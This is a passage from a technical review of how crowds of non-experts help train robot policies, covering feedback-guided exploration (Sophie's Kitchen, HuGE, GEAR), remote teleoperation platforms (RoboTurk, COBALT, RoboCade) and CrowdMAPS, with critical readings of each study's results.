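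Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a second control, for pointing at an object. If the player pointed at an object, such as the bowl, the agent picked at random among the actions that involved it. Otherwise, the agent chose according to what it had learned so far. The slider worked as before. The table gives the averages for 28 players, some with the pointing control and some without.

| Measure | Reward only | Reward and pointing |
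|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions taken | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Time spent in states on a fairly direct route to the cake | 60% | 72% |

Pointing halved the number of attempts. The lower rows show that the agent also visited half as many states and spent a larger share of its time in useful ones, which may explain the drop. In both groups, nearly all the failures came before the first success, when an agent knows least about where to look. HuGE, 17 years later, also used people's input to steer exploration. But Sophie's players still had to define the goal with the slider, so their mistakes could distort the reward.

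More than 75 people played a later version of the game on the web. In this version, players could point, and for some of them Sophie also looked at things before acting. When the agent rated several actions about equally, Sophie looked for one second at the object each action involved, so she looked around for longer when the agent was more uncertain.

The players were strangers on the internet, but they gave more of their help when the agent needed it because they could see from its looking that it was undecided. Without the looking, 36% of their pointing came when the agent had three or more equally good options. With it, the share rose to 48%, while the share that came when the agent had three options or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (Moments with exactly three options count in both groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The shift is modest, and the comparison measured when people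 helped, not how fast the agent learned.

### The kitchen crowd

The table lists the experiments in which real people guided HuGE or its successor, GEAR.

| Method and task | Trainers | Labels | Labels per trainer | Demonstrations at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuGE, simulated kitchen | 109 volunteers | 2,678 | 25 | None reported |
| HuGE, simulated kitchen | 4 people | 1,670 | 418 | None reported |
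| HuGE, simulated Four Rooms | A small group | 660 | Not reported | None reported |
| HuGE, simulated puck and walls | A small group | 2,780 | Not reported | None reported |
| HuGE, real robot moving socks | 1 person | 130 | 130 | 5 |
| HuGE, real robot drawing a letter | 1 person | 150 | 150 | 5 |
| GEAR, simulated Four Rooms | 66 Mechanical Turk workers | 445 | 7 | None reported |
| GEAR, simulated Four Rooms | 29 experts | 752 | 26 | None reported |
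| GEAR, simulated Four Rooms | 1 non-expert | 327 | 327 | None reported |
| GEAR, simulated Four Rooms | 1 expert | 341 | 341 | None reported |
| GEAR, real robot crossing a living room | 40 Mechanical Turk workers | 453 | 11 | About 10 |
| GEAR, real robot pushing a bowl | 22 Mechanical Turk workers | 200 | 9 | About 10 |

The 109 kitchen volunteers lived in 13 countries on three continents, but 72% were in the United States or Spain, and almost three quarters were under 35. The system asked for 20 answers after every 50 attempts by the simulated arm. If people answered every question, the arm made about 6,700 attempts while the system collected 2,678 answers.

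With this help, the agent learned to open all three doors, and it learned better than an agent whose answers came from a program. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers may have contained more information than the simple hand-written reward the program used. A person looking at the picture can notice things the reward leaves out, such as whether the hand is in a good position to pull.

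This result seems to conflict with the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, in which people's answers were often less useful than a program's. The difference is probably in the programs. The Atari program compared clips by the true reward, which was also the measure of success, so nobody could have given better answers. The kitchen crowd was compared with a program that used a rough, untuned formula. Doing better than that is still useful in practice, because a rough formula is often all that a project has.

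The crowd run also beat the run with four people, but the crowd gave 60% more labels, so the result doesn't show that a diverse crowd gives better guidance than a small group. Both runs asked for answers at the same rate, so the four people either took part in a shorter run or skipped more questions, and either could have affected the result. The four also answered more than 400 questions each, enough to get good at the job or bored with it. Torne and colleagues conclude only that a wider variety of feedback does not damage performance. Testing whether diversity caused the gain would require giving both groups the same number of questions and repeating the experiment several times with new people.

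The volunteers, many of them well-educated acquaintances of the team's collaborators, were also an easy crowd to work with. The introductory video showed them the order of the doors, which is the hardest thing to guess from a single picture. Paid strangers who skipped the video would probably make more mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show how many more the agent could tolerate.

### Experts and non-experts on the same task

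Balsells and colleagues tested whether expertise matters by training GEAR in Four Rooms with four different sources of answers. The first was 66 Mechanical Turk workers who remained after a screening test removed 12 others. The second was 29 people from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science and robotics but with no connection to the project. The third was an acquaintance of the researchers who knew nothing about robotics, and the fourth was someone who knew both the field and the algorithm well.

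The agent learned the task with all four. Balsells and colleagues conclude that GEAR can learn from non-experts without any loss of performance. The test supports this for Four Rooms, where the agent is a point on a flat map and the trainer only has to see which of two points is closer to the goal, allowing for the walls. Expertise in robotics is little help with that. It might help more in judging whether a gripper has a firm hold on a mug, or whether an arm has twisted into a position it can't continue from.

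Four Rooms is also a forgiving task, since HuGE succeeded there even with very noisy synthetic answers. Two groups could therefore give answers of quite different quality and both produce a successful agent. Learning speed would be a more sensitive measure, but the experts gave 69% more labels than the Mechanical Turk workers, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Comparing how often each group chose the wrong state would be simpler, since a program can calculate the correct answer for every pair in Four Rooms.

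The test is more informative about whether a project can divide the work among many people. The single non-expert answered 327 questions, which would take about 55 minutes at the Mechanical Turk workers' rate of about ten seconds per question. The 66 workers spent about two minutes each and trained an agent that also succeeded. So in this case, many people working briefly could replace one person working for about an hour. For a project that can't find such a person, or that needs answers in the middle of the night, this may matter more than whether the crowd is as good as experts.

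### Real robots

In the living-room experiment, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to drive between opposite corners of a room full of obstacles. It had four actions (turn left, turn right, go forward, stay still) and 25 steps per trip. The crowd gave 453 answers over eight hours of robot time. At ten seconds each, the answers add up to about an hour and a quarter of human attention.

The second GEAR robot was a Franka arm, a common research robot, that had to push a round object between two corners of a small arena. The object slides off to one side unless the arm keeps correcting, so a fixed sequence of moves doesn't work. The 22 workers gave their 200 answers in one hour. About every 30 minutes, somebody had to nudge the object out of a corner when it got stuck.

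Balsells and colleagues report that both robots kept improving and learned their tasks. But experts had done a good deal of work before the crowd took part. They had guided each robot through about ten demonstrations by remote control. For the TurtleBot, they had also installed an overhead camera that tracked the robot's position and heading using coloured half-spheres on top of it, and used the camera's depth sensor to stop it hitting the furniture. The policy therefore received three numbers giving position and heading instead of an image of the room. Balsells and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and say the camera system needs considerable tuning.

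How much the crowd added is unknown. Each robot started from demonstrations and practiced for hours, and GEAR learns from practice even when no answers come in. Balsells and colleagues compared GEAR with other methods only in simulation, where the answers were synthetic. The runs on real robots show that a crowd's answers, ten demonstrations and some practice are together enough for these tasks. Repeating each run with the same demonstrations but no answers would show what the answers contributed, and would take about eight more hours for the TurtleBot and one for the arm.

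HuGE's real-robot experiments each relied on one annotator, so they are evidence about sparse guidance but not about crowds. They were harder than GEAR's in one respect, because the policy worked from small camera images. A robot arm learned to pick up socks and put them down elsewhere while one annotator gave 130 answers. Torne and colleagues put the training time at 20 hours in one place and about 30 in another, so the annotator answered once every nine to fourteen minutes on average, which a person could easily fit around other work.

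In the other experiment, the arm learned to draw the letter U on an erasable board over about six hours. Each drawing took 12 steps with five possible actions per step, and every stray mark stayed on the board, so only one sequence of actions was right. A robot choosing at random would find it about once in 244 million attempts. The five demonstrations probably accounted for much of the success, although Torne and colleagues describe them as suboptimal. The researchers also had to keep the random exploration short, because the policy learned little from drawings with stray lines. They had no formula for scoring the drawings, so two people rated the results from 0 to 10.

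Neither team reports the full cost of its robot experiments. The labels are easy to count, and the GEAR workers' pay per question is known, but recording demonstrations, tuning cameras and standing by to free stuck objects all take expert time. If a project saves an expert a few hours of labelling, tuning the cameras could easily take up that time.

### Other kinds of advice from crowds

Other teams have asked crowds different questions about robots. PlanIt, a 2015 system that Balsells and colleagues cite, used a large crowd's preferences to teach robots to plan paths. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, mention two more examples. Forbes and colleagues (2014) combined many people's corrections to a robot's actions so that one skill would work for different users. Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many people's opinions about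 where a robot can park without being a nuisance.

An expert can tell whether a microwave is open at least as well as a volunteer can, so in the kitchen task the crowd is a cheaper or more convenient source of the same information. The parking question is different because where a robot is in the way depends on what the people around it think, and no expert can answer for them. A crowd is the best source for this kind of question, provided that it resembles the people who will have to live with the robot. The crowds in the HuGE and GEAR experiments were not chosen for that resemblance, which the microwave task didn't require.

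### Reusing a crowd's answers

A live crowd makes an experiment hard to repeat, as Isbell and colleagues found in LambdaMOO. Researchers can instead record people's answers once and share them for others to train agents on. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) offers a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, along with large sets of crowdsourced answers about decision-making tasks and standard learning algorithms to test on them. Two algorithms can then learn from the same answers, which would have avoided the unequal label counts in the kitchen and in Four Rooms.

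The disadvantage is that people judged only recordings made before the new agent's training began, so no one could vote against a strange habit it developed, like the endless rallies in Pong.

Recorded answers from real people have also exposed weaknesses that synthetic answers hide. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a method that chooses which comparisons to ask for. The researchers ran their main experiments with synthetic answers, then tried crowd answers that Yuan and colleagues had collected in 2023. The method, which assumes a single trainer, had difficulty with the crowd answers, and the researchers think the likely reason is that those answers mixed several different preferences.

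This explanation is plausible. If it is correct, it would particularly affect methods that choose their own questions, because they select pairs about which their model is uncertain. If the model is uncertain because the crowd is evenly split between the two clips, another answer won't resolve the uncertainty, and the method may keep selecting the same kind of pair.

### Crowds made of software

Much of the recent research on learning from crowds simulates the crowd. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learns from several simulated trainers of uncertain reliability and asks for feedback on the actions it is least sure about. Kim and colleagues group users with similar preferences and train one policy for each group. They tested this on simulated running and walking robots, using modelled users with noise added to their answers. *Steerable Pluralistic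 Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) represents a crowd's conflicting wishes with tasks that have several separate rewards, such as driving fast, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions.

Kim, Kalra and their colleagues are working on a problem that Cobot had in 2000, when most users gave too few responses for it to learn what they liked. Cobot learned about each user separately, so what it learned from User M didn't help it with anyone else. Kim and colleagues use the answers of similar users to help learn the preferences of a user who has given few answers. Kalra and colleagues first look for the main ways preferences differ across the crowd, without needing to know who gave which answer, and then ask a new person a few questions to work out where that person stands.

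Both methods could have helped with Cobot's quieter users, but simulated users can't confirm it. Simulation lets researchers run the same experiment hundreds of times. It also lets them check a learned preference against the true one, which is impossible with real people. But it leaves out whatever the researchers didn't think to program. Researchers learned by watching real people that Cobot's users got bored, rewarded the wrong action by accident and went quiet when they were satisfied, and that Sophie's players used a slider meant for past actions to ask for future ones.

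## What does it take for a non-expert to demonstrate a task remotely?

A non-expert can demonstrate simple tasks remotely with a phone, a web browser and a few minutes of practice, if the connection is fast and the task doesn't depend on touch or a fine sense of depth. Demonstrating a task is harder than giving guidance because the operator has to control the robot from start to finish without a break, and the policy will imitate the operator's mistakes along with the good moves.

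### A session step by step

In teleoperation, the robot's hand copies the movements of something the operator holds. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *RoboTurk*, built an early platform that let people do this from far away with an iPhone. COBALT, the 2026 platform by Agarwal and colleagues, works in much the same way:

1. The operator opens a web page and connects a phone. A server gives the operator a simulated robot, or a real one if one is free.
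2. The phone tracks its own pose (its position and orientation) by combining its camera picture with its motion sensors. Phone games use the same software to place a cartoon figure on a real table.
3. The phone sends each change in its pose to the server, 20 times a second.
4. The server works out where the robot's hand should go and which joint angles would put it there. A controller then turns the joints toward those angles.
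5. A video of the scene streams back to the browser, and the operator corrects the movement by eye.
6. At every step, the system records the state and the action. Successful attempts go into the dataset.

RoboTurk's controller in step 4 uses a simple rule:

joint speed = k × (target angle − current angle)

If k is 5 per second and a joint is 10° short of its target, the joint starts turning at 50° per second and slows as it gets closer. After a fifth of a second, 3.7° remain. The robot therefore trails slightly behind the phone, and this lag also smooths out some of the shaking in the operator's hand.

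Some robot movements are longer than a person can reach, so RoboTurk lets operators switch control off, bring the phone back to a comfortable position and carry on. To protect real robots, COBALT cuts off control if the phone suddenly moves too fast, for example because the operator has dropped it.

### Delay, depth and touch

Delay affects the operator twice, because the command has to reach the robot and the picture has to come back. If each trip takes 120 milliseconds, about the time a signal takes between California and China, and the robot's hand is moving at 10 centimetres per second, the hand is already 1.2 centimetres past a cup when the operator sees it arrive there. It travels another 1.2 centimetres before the command to stop reaches the robot. Even an operator who reacts instantly would overshoot by 2.4 centimetres.

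People compensate for delay by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 10 people used a joystick to steer a simulated wheeled robot along a route, with their commands delayed by up to half a second. Speed and accuracy first became significantly worse at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to cross the Pacific and return, which falls in that range.

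Network delay slowed people down in some tests of RoboTurk but not in others. When eight students worked over a simulated connection with 120 milliseconds of delay each way, their times didn't change significantly. But when people in California used a server in China, they took 24 seconds longer on an assembly task and 28 seconds longer on a sorting task than with a server in Oregon. Phone users had averaged 90 seconds on the sorting task in the earlier tests, so 28 seconds is a substantial increase. Mandlekar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that control across the Pacific made no significant difference. Their figures better support the weaker claim that people could still finish the tasks. Delays can also be much longer. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), the delay averaged about a second and sometimes rose further, and participants found the distant robot less responsive than a local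 one.

Judging depth through a camera is hard even on a fast connection. In *SPARK-Remote*, Imdieke and Desingh (2025) had an expert operator move chess pieces with a two-armed robot. The task took 27.6 seconds in the same room as the robot and 65.8 seconds through a single camera. The video lagged by only a tenth of a second, and they attribute most of the slowdown to the missing depth perception. A beginner would have to work without it while still learning the controls.

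In a larger experiment, *PUPPET* (Vats, Groshev and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used a mobile robot to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. After a practice attempt, they averaged 72.1 seconds in the room with the robot and 95.0 seconds when they watched three camera feeds on a monitor. They used the same keyboard and joystick both times, so the 23-second difference probably comes from the view. They averaged 68.7 seconds with a virtual-reality headset that showed a live 3D copy of the laboratory. With the headset, they also moved the arm with their own tracked hands, so either the better view or the more natural control could explain the faster time.

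The headset also produced more usable recordings. In automatic checks for missing data, implausible movements and help from a technician, 85.6% of the headset trials passed, compared with 66.0% of the monitor trials. But the 3D copy needs motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, and a headset doesn't guarantee good depth perception. In *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), virtual reality added 142 seconds to the completion time, which the paper attributes to limited depth perception.

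Touch is the hardest sense to replace. Someone holding a mug can feel it begin to slip, but a remote operator has to guess this from the picture, and the robot's fingers often hide the point of contact. In a small pilot for *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026), the lack of touch led to grasps that small errors could break. *HapticWorld* (2026) reports that operators who couldn't feel contact in a simulator applied forces both above and below the normal range. When they could feel it, they recorded more demonstrations in the same time, and policies trained on those demonstrations did better.

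Some of the remedies are cheap. Imdieke and Desingh built a $25 glove with six vibrating motors, which cut the remote chess time by 8 seconds. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembled gears with and without visual cues about force and touch. With the cues, 93 of 100 attempts succeeded in 65 minutes, compared with 85 of 100 in 75 minutes without them, or 86 successes an hour instead of 68. A crowd platform could probably show similar cues on a worker's display without sending anyone special equipment, although the robot would need the sensors.

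In RoboTurk, the operator's phone vibrates when the simulated arm touches something, so the operator learns that contact has happened but little about where or how hard. More precise feedback requires special hardware. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, used a 32-pixel tactile display to reproduce the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip, which made demonstrations faster and more consistent across operators. Few people have such a device at home.

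### From RoboTurk to COBALT

RoboTurk started a separate simulator for each person who logged in. Remote contractors made 3,224 attempts at sorting objects into bins and fitting nuts onto pegs, and 2,218 of them succeeded. The successful recordings added up to 137.5 hours, but the platform ran for only 22 hours, so on average at least six people must have been working at once.

Mandlekar and colleagues helped an agent explore by starting its practice from states that people had reached in the recordings. The agent got a reward only for finishing a simplified version of each task. Without demonstrations, it scored zero on both tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations, it averaged 641 out of 1,000 on the bin task and 775 on the peg task. More demonstrations generally helped, but the results varied widely between runs, and ten demonstrations were enough to average 663 on the peg task.

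The number of real robots limited data collection more than the number of people did. Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, connected 54 remote users to three robot arms. Only one person could control an arm at a time, so the others waited in a queue. Each user had a five-minute tutorial and a supervised first hour, and staff watched the robots throughout. In a week, the users recorded 2,144 demonstrations (111 hours) of searching a cluttered bin, stacking cups and bowls, and flattening laundry.

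The laundry recordings were too varied for the policy to imitate. One person might pull a towel flat by its left corner and another by its right. A policy that averages the two reaches for the middle, which neither person did. Training on all the laundry data failed, and Mandlekar and colleagues had some success only after they cut the recordings down to the part where the arm moves to a corner of the towel and lifts it. A crowd's variety can still be useful for exploration, as in the 2018 experiment.

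COBALT returned mainly to simulation and made it cheaper to serve many people. A graphics processor is good at doing the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once, so COBALT runs several copies of a scene in a single program, one for each operator. Each phone's commands go into a fast shared memory. At every step, the program picks up the latest command from each operator, moves all the robots together, draws each scene and sends each operator their own video. The operators never see one another's robots, and each can join or leave without interrupting the rest.

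| Operators sharing one processor | Time per simulation step | Graphics memory used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 ms | 3.40 GB |
| 2 | 51 ms | 3.41 GB |
| 4 | 60 ms | 3.55 GB |
| 8 | 79 ms | 3.88 GB |

Each step takes only 1.7 times as long with eight operators as with one, and uses barely more memory. Agarwal and colleagues describe the platform as running at 20 steps a second for up to eight people, but a step of 79 milliseconds allows only about 13 a second, so the program presumably skips some commands. They set a limit of four operators to keep control comfortable, which still cuts the computing cost per demonstration to about a quarter. In a stress test with 256 simulated clients on eight processors, each step took 187 milliseconds. At that speed, a person on a long-distance connection would probably face more delay than the level at which Chen and colleagues saw performance drop.

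### Phone, headset, mouse or keyboard

Agarwal and colleagues compared four devices with 12 people. Each person used two devices, so about six people tried each one. They each gave five successful demonstrations per device on each of four simulated tasks. A 3D mouse is a small joystick that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. Jitter measures how abruptly the robot's hand changes speed. The errors come from a separate exercise in matching a target pose. Jitter and errors have no units, so they are useful only for comparing devices.

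| Measure | Phone | VR headset | 3D mouse | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion time | 30.0 s | 25.6 s | 31.1 s | 46.5 s |
| Reset rate | 28.6% | 42.0% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Jitter in position | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Jitter in rotation | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Error in position | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Error in rotation | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Willing to use it again (1–5) | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

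The headset was fastest, but its users started over more often. If the reset rate is the share of attempts that people abandoned, and an abandoned attempt takes as long as a successful one, people needed about 42 seconds per success with a phone, 44 with a headset and 75 with a keyboard, counting abandoned attempts. On this estimate, the headset is no longer faster than the phone, and the keyboard falls further behind. The phone also gave the smoothest and most accurate movements. Six people used each device, so some of these differences could come from who happened to get which one.

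Older and newer tests support the general order. In the 2018 tests, sorting took 79 seconds with a headset's hand controller, 90 with a phone, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard, though the difference between the hand controller and the phone was not significant. In *TeleDex* (2026), people were slower with a 3D mouse than with a phone and had trouble controlling rotation on a keyboard, even though they had used those devices before and had never used a phone app of this kind. The phone is the obvious choice for a remote crowd because people already own one. RoboTurk required an iPhone, but COBALT also works on Android phones.

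### What practice adds

Beginners are slower than experienced operators, though the difference is often modest. *SPOT* (2026) compared seven people who were new to robot teleoperation with three who had used it or similar interfaces. The newcomers took between 14% and 61% longer, depending on the task and the display. In a 2019 study with real robots, users finished tasks faster as they gained experience. They turned the phone more rather than moving it harder, which suggests that they had learned to use the robot's wrist.

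COBALT speeds this up with a short training curriculum. Trainees first move the gripper to targets that appear at random, then line up a beam with a circle, then do both at once. Harder versions add time limits, and in the last exercise trainees trace lines that get thinner.

Half of the 12 people in the device study took this curriculum before the main tasks. They finished sooner and reset less often with every device. Both differences were statistically significant (test statistic −4.26, p < 0.0001 for completion time; −4.88, p = 0.000001 for resets).

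These p-values probably overstate the certainty. With only 12 people, a statistic of −4.26 would give a p-value of about 0.0008, so the test must have counted each demonstration separately. Demonstrations by the same person tend to be alike, and a few naturally skilled people in the trained group could produce much of the difference. The trained group also had more time with the controls, so a fairer test of the curriculum would let the other group play freely with the robot for the same amount of time.

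### The nine-country pilot

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, 50-odd inexperienced operators recorded 6,746 demonstrations with their phones in five days. The published total of 7,510 also includes 764 from the user studies. Operators averaged at most about 135 demonstrations and 50 minutes of successful recording each, far more than the two minutes a typical kitchen volunteer gave.

To remove clumsy recordings, COBALT adds up how far the robot's hand travelled between each recorded position and the next:

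path length = sum of the distances between successive positions

The filter keeps the half of the demonstrations with the shortest hand paths. If the hand goes straight to a mug 30 centimetres away, the path is 30 centimetres long. If it overshoots by 10 centimetres and comes back, the path is 50 centimetres long. The filter needs no human reviewer and catches most detours and repeated attempts to grasp an object.

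But a good demonstration can have a long path. The hand travels farther when the objects start farther apart, so the filter may favour easy starting positions. It also discards recordings in which someone missed the mug and recovered, and a policy trained without such examples may not be able to recover from its own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues take the success of the trained policies as confirmation that the filter works, but they report no comparison with a policy trained on the unfiltered data.

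They trained policies with four imitation-learning algorithms and gave each policy 50 attempts per task. The table gives the best of the four results.

| Task | Demonstrations collected | Average length | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 1,294 | 6 s | 100% |
| Pour a ball from a mug into a bin | 1,026 | 17 s | 68% |
| Stack three cubes | 1,112 | 19 s | 60% |
| Put a banana in a drawer | 1,023 | 24 s | 94% |
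| Fit three parts together | 1,007 | 26 s | 50% |
| Kitchen task with a pot and a stove | 1,284 | 48 s | 12% |

The kitchen task has five stages: putting bread in a pot, putting the pot on a stove, turning on the switch, moving the pot to a marked area and turning the switch off. If a policy completes each stage 65% of the time, it completes all five only 12% of the time. Small weaknesses compound on long tasks, and about 1,300 demonstrations weren't enough to remove them.

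Success also depends heavily on the algorithm. On stacking, two algorithms never succeeded and the other two succeeded about 60% of the time with the same data, so low scores don't prove that the crowd's demonstrations were poor. Expert demonstrations of the same tasks would show how much of the shortfall comes from the operators.

### Giving people a reason to take part

Recording a hundred demonstrations is tedious, and two projects tried to make people want to do it. The first, *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), placed a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks. Users stood beside the robot rather than working remotely, and moved a pair of small arms, which the larger ones copied. After a tutorial of under a minute, they could pick up sweets with the robot and keep them. In all, 231 people took part in 817 sessions.

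Users put more effort into tasks with better rewards. On the first day, the robot could pick up either Hi-Chews or Tootsie Rolls, and in a separate survey 13 of 16 people preferred Hi-Chews. Users spent twice as long picking up Hi-Chews as Tootsie Rolls, though the two tasks were almost equally difficult.

Interest mattered too. When people could take a Hi-Chew from an open bin or a closed plastic bag, they spent over four times as long on the bag. Opening and closing a bag takes longer than reaching into a bin, so they may not have made four times as many attempts, but the result shows that people will choose a harder task for the same sweet.

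However, the fun also distracted users from the set tasks. They spent only 54% of their time on those tasks and 36% playing freely, for example by trying to unwrap the sweets with the robot. The tutorial took up the rest.

People who looked at the leaderboard gave significantly more demonstrations, and better ones. Mirchandani and colleagues scored quality by hand, mainly by how smoothly people moved and how often they had to retry. But people chose whether to look, and those already keen or skilled were probably more likely to. Showing the leaderboard to a random half of the users would test whether it caused the difference. The points also depended on users' own reports of success, which worked among students in a café but would encourage cheating on a paid platform.

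Policies trained on a mix of the crowd's recordings and expert demonstrations did worse on four of six tasks than policies trained on the expert data alone. When the researchers added a final round of training on only the expert data, the policies did better than the expert-only ones on four of the six tasks, by 5 to 20 points. On the jelly-bean dispenser, where people's methods varied most, adding the crowd's recordings lowered performance with or without the final round.

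The second project, *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025), brought the idea to remote control by turning robot tasks into games with sound effects, progress bars, badges and a leaderboard. For example, a player checks out toy groceries from a receipt instead of practising with a bottle and a scanner, and gets a beep and virtual confetti for each item. The player controls a real robot arm by moving a 3D-printed miniature of it.

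Eighteen novices tried the games and a plain interface, seven of them from a different US state. They rated the games 24% more enjoyable and 27% more intuitive than the plain interface, and felt 24% more motivated to continue. They completed 77.1% of the tasks with the games and 69.7% with the plain interface.

The game elements may not explain all of the extra completions. The game interface displayed a 3D view that moved with the robot's hand to give a sense of depth, and a virtual beam that marked where the gripper was pointing, while the plain interface displayed several camera views. Operators lose so much time without depth perception that the view alone could account for the difference. Each person also took part for an hour at most, which is too short to tell whether badges bring anyone back the following week.

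Recordings from the games did help robots with more practical work. Mirchandani and colleagues added 200 game demonstrations to 80 or 150 ordinary ones for each of three related tasks, and success rates rose by 16 to 56 percentage points. For example, a policy that tidied a desk in 12% of its attempts improved to 28%. They didn't test adding 200 ordinary demonstrations instead, so the results don't show how game data compares with the usual kind. The platform doesn't yet reward careful play, and Mirchandani and colleagues suggest giving points for high-quality movements. Two of their best players had a lot of experience with video games but none with robots.

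### Adding words and videos

People can also teach a robot without controlling it. *TeachAnything* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform that accepts three kinds of input about the same task. A person can explain the task in words, upload or record a video of it, and control a simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse or with hand gestures in front of a camera. The platform stores all three in a common format.

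Each kind of input provides something the others lack. People can explain in words a reason that no recording shows, such as keeping a cup upright because it is full. A video lets them use their own hands, with their normal sense of touch and depth, but it doesn't contain the commands a robot would need to make the same movements, which teleoperation provides. Liu and colleagues have not yet run a user study or trained a policy on the platform's data, so it is unclear whether a crowd would use all three, or whether an agent would learn more from them than from teleoperation alone.

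## Can a crowd add to demonstrations recorded by experts?

A crowd can improve a policy trained on an expert's demonstrations by suggesting other moves that would have worked at points in those demonstrations. In *CrowdMAPS*, Song and colleagues used this approach to raise a real robot arm's average success rate from 38.7% to 74.2%. The crowd never controlled the arm, but an expert had to record the demonstrations and a researcher checked every suggestion.

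### Several actions for one moment

Teleoperation occupies one robot per person, so people may have to queue, as RoboTurk's users did. It also records only one action in each state, even if others would have worked just as well. For example, if a robot has to sort two cubes, the expert picks up one first, and the recording doesn't show that starting with the other would have been equally good.

CrowdMAPS collects the missing alternatives as follows:

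1. An expert performs the task on the real robot as a series of goal poses. Each one specifies where the gripper should go next, how it should be turned, and whether it should be open or closed. A motion planner works out how to get there.
2. The system picks out the keyframes, which are the start of the task and each moment when the robot has reached one goal and needs another.
3. Software finds the objects in the camera pictures, estimates their positions, and builds a 3D copy of the scene.
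4. A remote trainer opens the copy in a web browser, beside the real camera views, a written instruction and an example video. The trainer drags and turns the gripper to a suitable next pose, can watch a simulation of the arm moving there, and submits it.
5. A researcher accepts or rejects the answer. The system stores accepted answers alongside the expert's own action.

K is the number of actions stored for each state. An ordinary demonstration has K = 1, and K = 10 means the expert's action plus nine from the crowd. The robot doesn't have to wait for the crowd's answers, so any number of people can work at once, even weeks after the recording. Some keyframes have only one sensible action, such as closing the gripper, and need no extra answers. In a task where the robot puts a cube in a drawer, 11 of the 17 steps leave room for alternatives.

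### Why extra actions help

During training, a calculation called the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers. With limited data, the gradient depends partly on luck: which states the expert visited, and which action the expert happened to choose in each. Song and colleagues prove that storing K actions per state shrinks the second part:

variance of the gradient = (variance from the choice of action) / K + (variance from the choice of states)

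Suppose the two parts are 8 and 2, for a total of 10. At K = 10, the total falls to 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. Even at K = 100, it would be 2.08, because extra actions don't reduce the second part. Ten times as many independent states would reduce the total to 1 but take ten times as much robot time.

The proof assumes that the K actions are independent and valid, as if a good expert had chosen afresh each time. Real crowd answers may not be independent, because everybody sees the same instruction, video and 3D copy. If the copy shows a cup a centimetre too far to the left, most answers will be too far left as well. When answers have a correlation of ρ, the part due to the choice of action shrinks only to this fraction of its original size:

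(1 + (K − 1) × ρ) / K

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.2, that is 28% instead of 10%. If invalid answers get through, or crowd members make the same mistake, the gradient may also become steadier but point in the wrong direction.

### Results on the real robot

Song and colleagues tested CrowdMAPS on five tasks, using answers from their 47 trainers, most of them new to robot arms. Besides the drawer task, the robot had to lower a pole into a hollow cylinder, pour nails from a cup, sort cubes by colour and press a light switch. They trained policies with different values of K and different numbers of recordings, and tested each policy 25 times. The table averages the success rates over the numbers of recordings. In the last column, random variations of the expert's action replace the nine crowd answers.

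| Task | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 10, random variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 12% | 52% | 76% | 76% | 4% |
| Insertion | 52% | 67% | 66% | 74% | 58% |
| Pouring | 52% | 60% | 62% | 84% | 45% |
| Sorting | 23% | 28% | 46% | 62% | 23% |
| Switches | 31% | 46% | 54% | 77% | 54% |
| Average of all settings | 38.7% | 51.3% | 58.4% | 74.2% | 43.3% |

With 25 trials, a policy whose true success rate is 50% could easily score between 30% and 70%. The overall averages are much more reliable because each comes from 450 trials.

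Extra answers seem to help in two ways. In Insertion, the pole has only one right place, and the crowd's answers were typically within 3 millimetres of each other, so the benefit probably comes from averaging out small errors. In Sorting, either cube is a correct choice, and the crowd's answers formed separate groups about 12 centimetres apart. A policy trained with K = 1 often aimed between the two cubes. At K = 10, its predictions split into two clear groups, one for each cube.

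The variance formula can't easily explain all of the gain, because the training didn't weight the actions equally. At K = 2, the expert's action had a weight of 60 and the crowd's had 5. With these weights, two independent actions reduce the gradient's variance only about as much as 1.2 equally weighted ones, yet average success rose by almost 13 points. At K = 10, the expert's action had a weight of 20 and each of the others had 5, which is equivalent to about 6.8 equally weighted actions. Song and colleagues haven't tested other weightings.

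The random variations had about the same spread as the crowd's answers within each group, but they helped much less. On Insertion, success fell from 88% with 40 recordings to 52% with 60. One likely reason is that the noise shifted each of the arm's joints independently, whereas a person who moves the gripper to the other side of a cube also turns it to face the cube. A smarter program might come closer to matching the crowd. Song and colleagues suggest, for example, generating alternatives from a task's symmetries, though somebody would still have to check that they work.

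### Crowd answers or more expert recordings?

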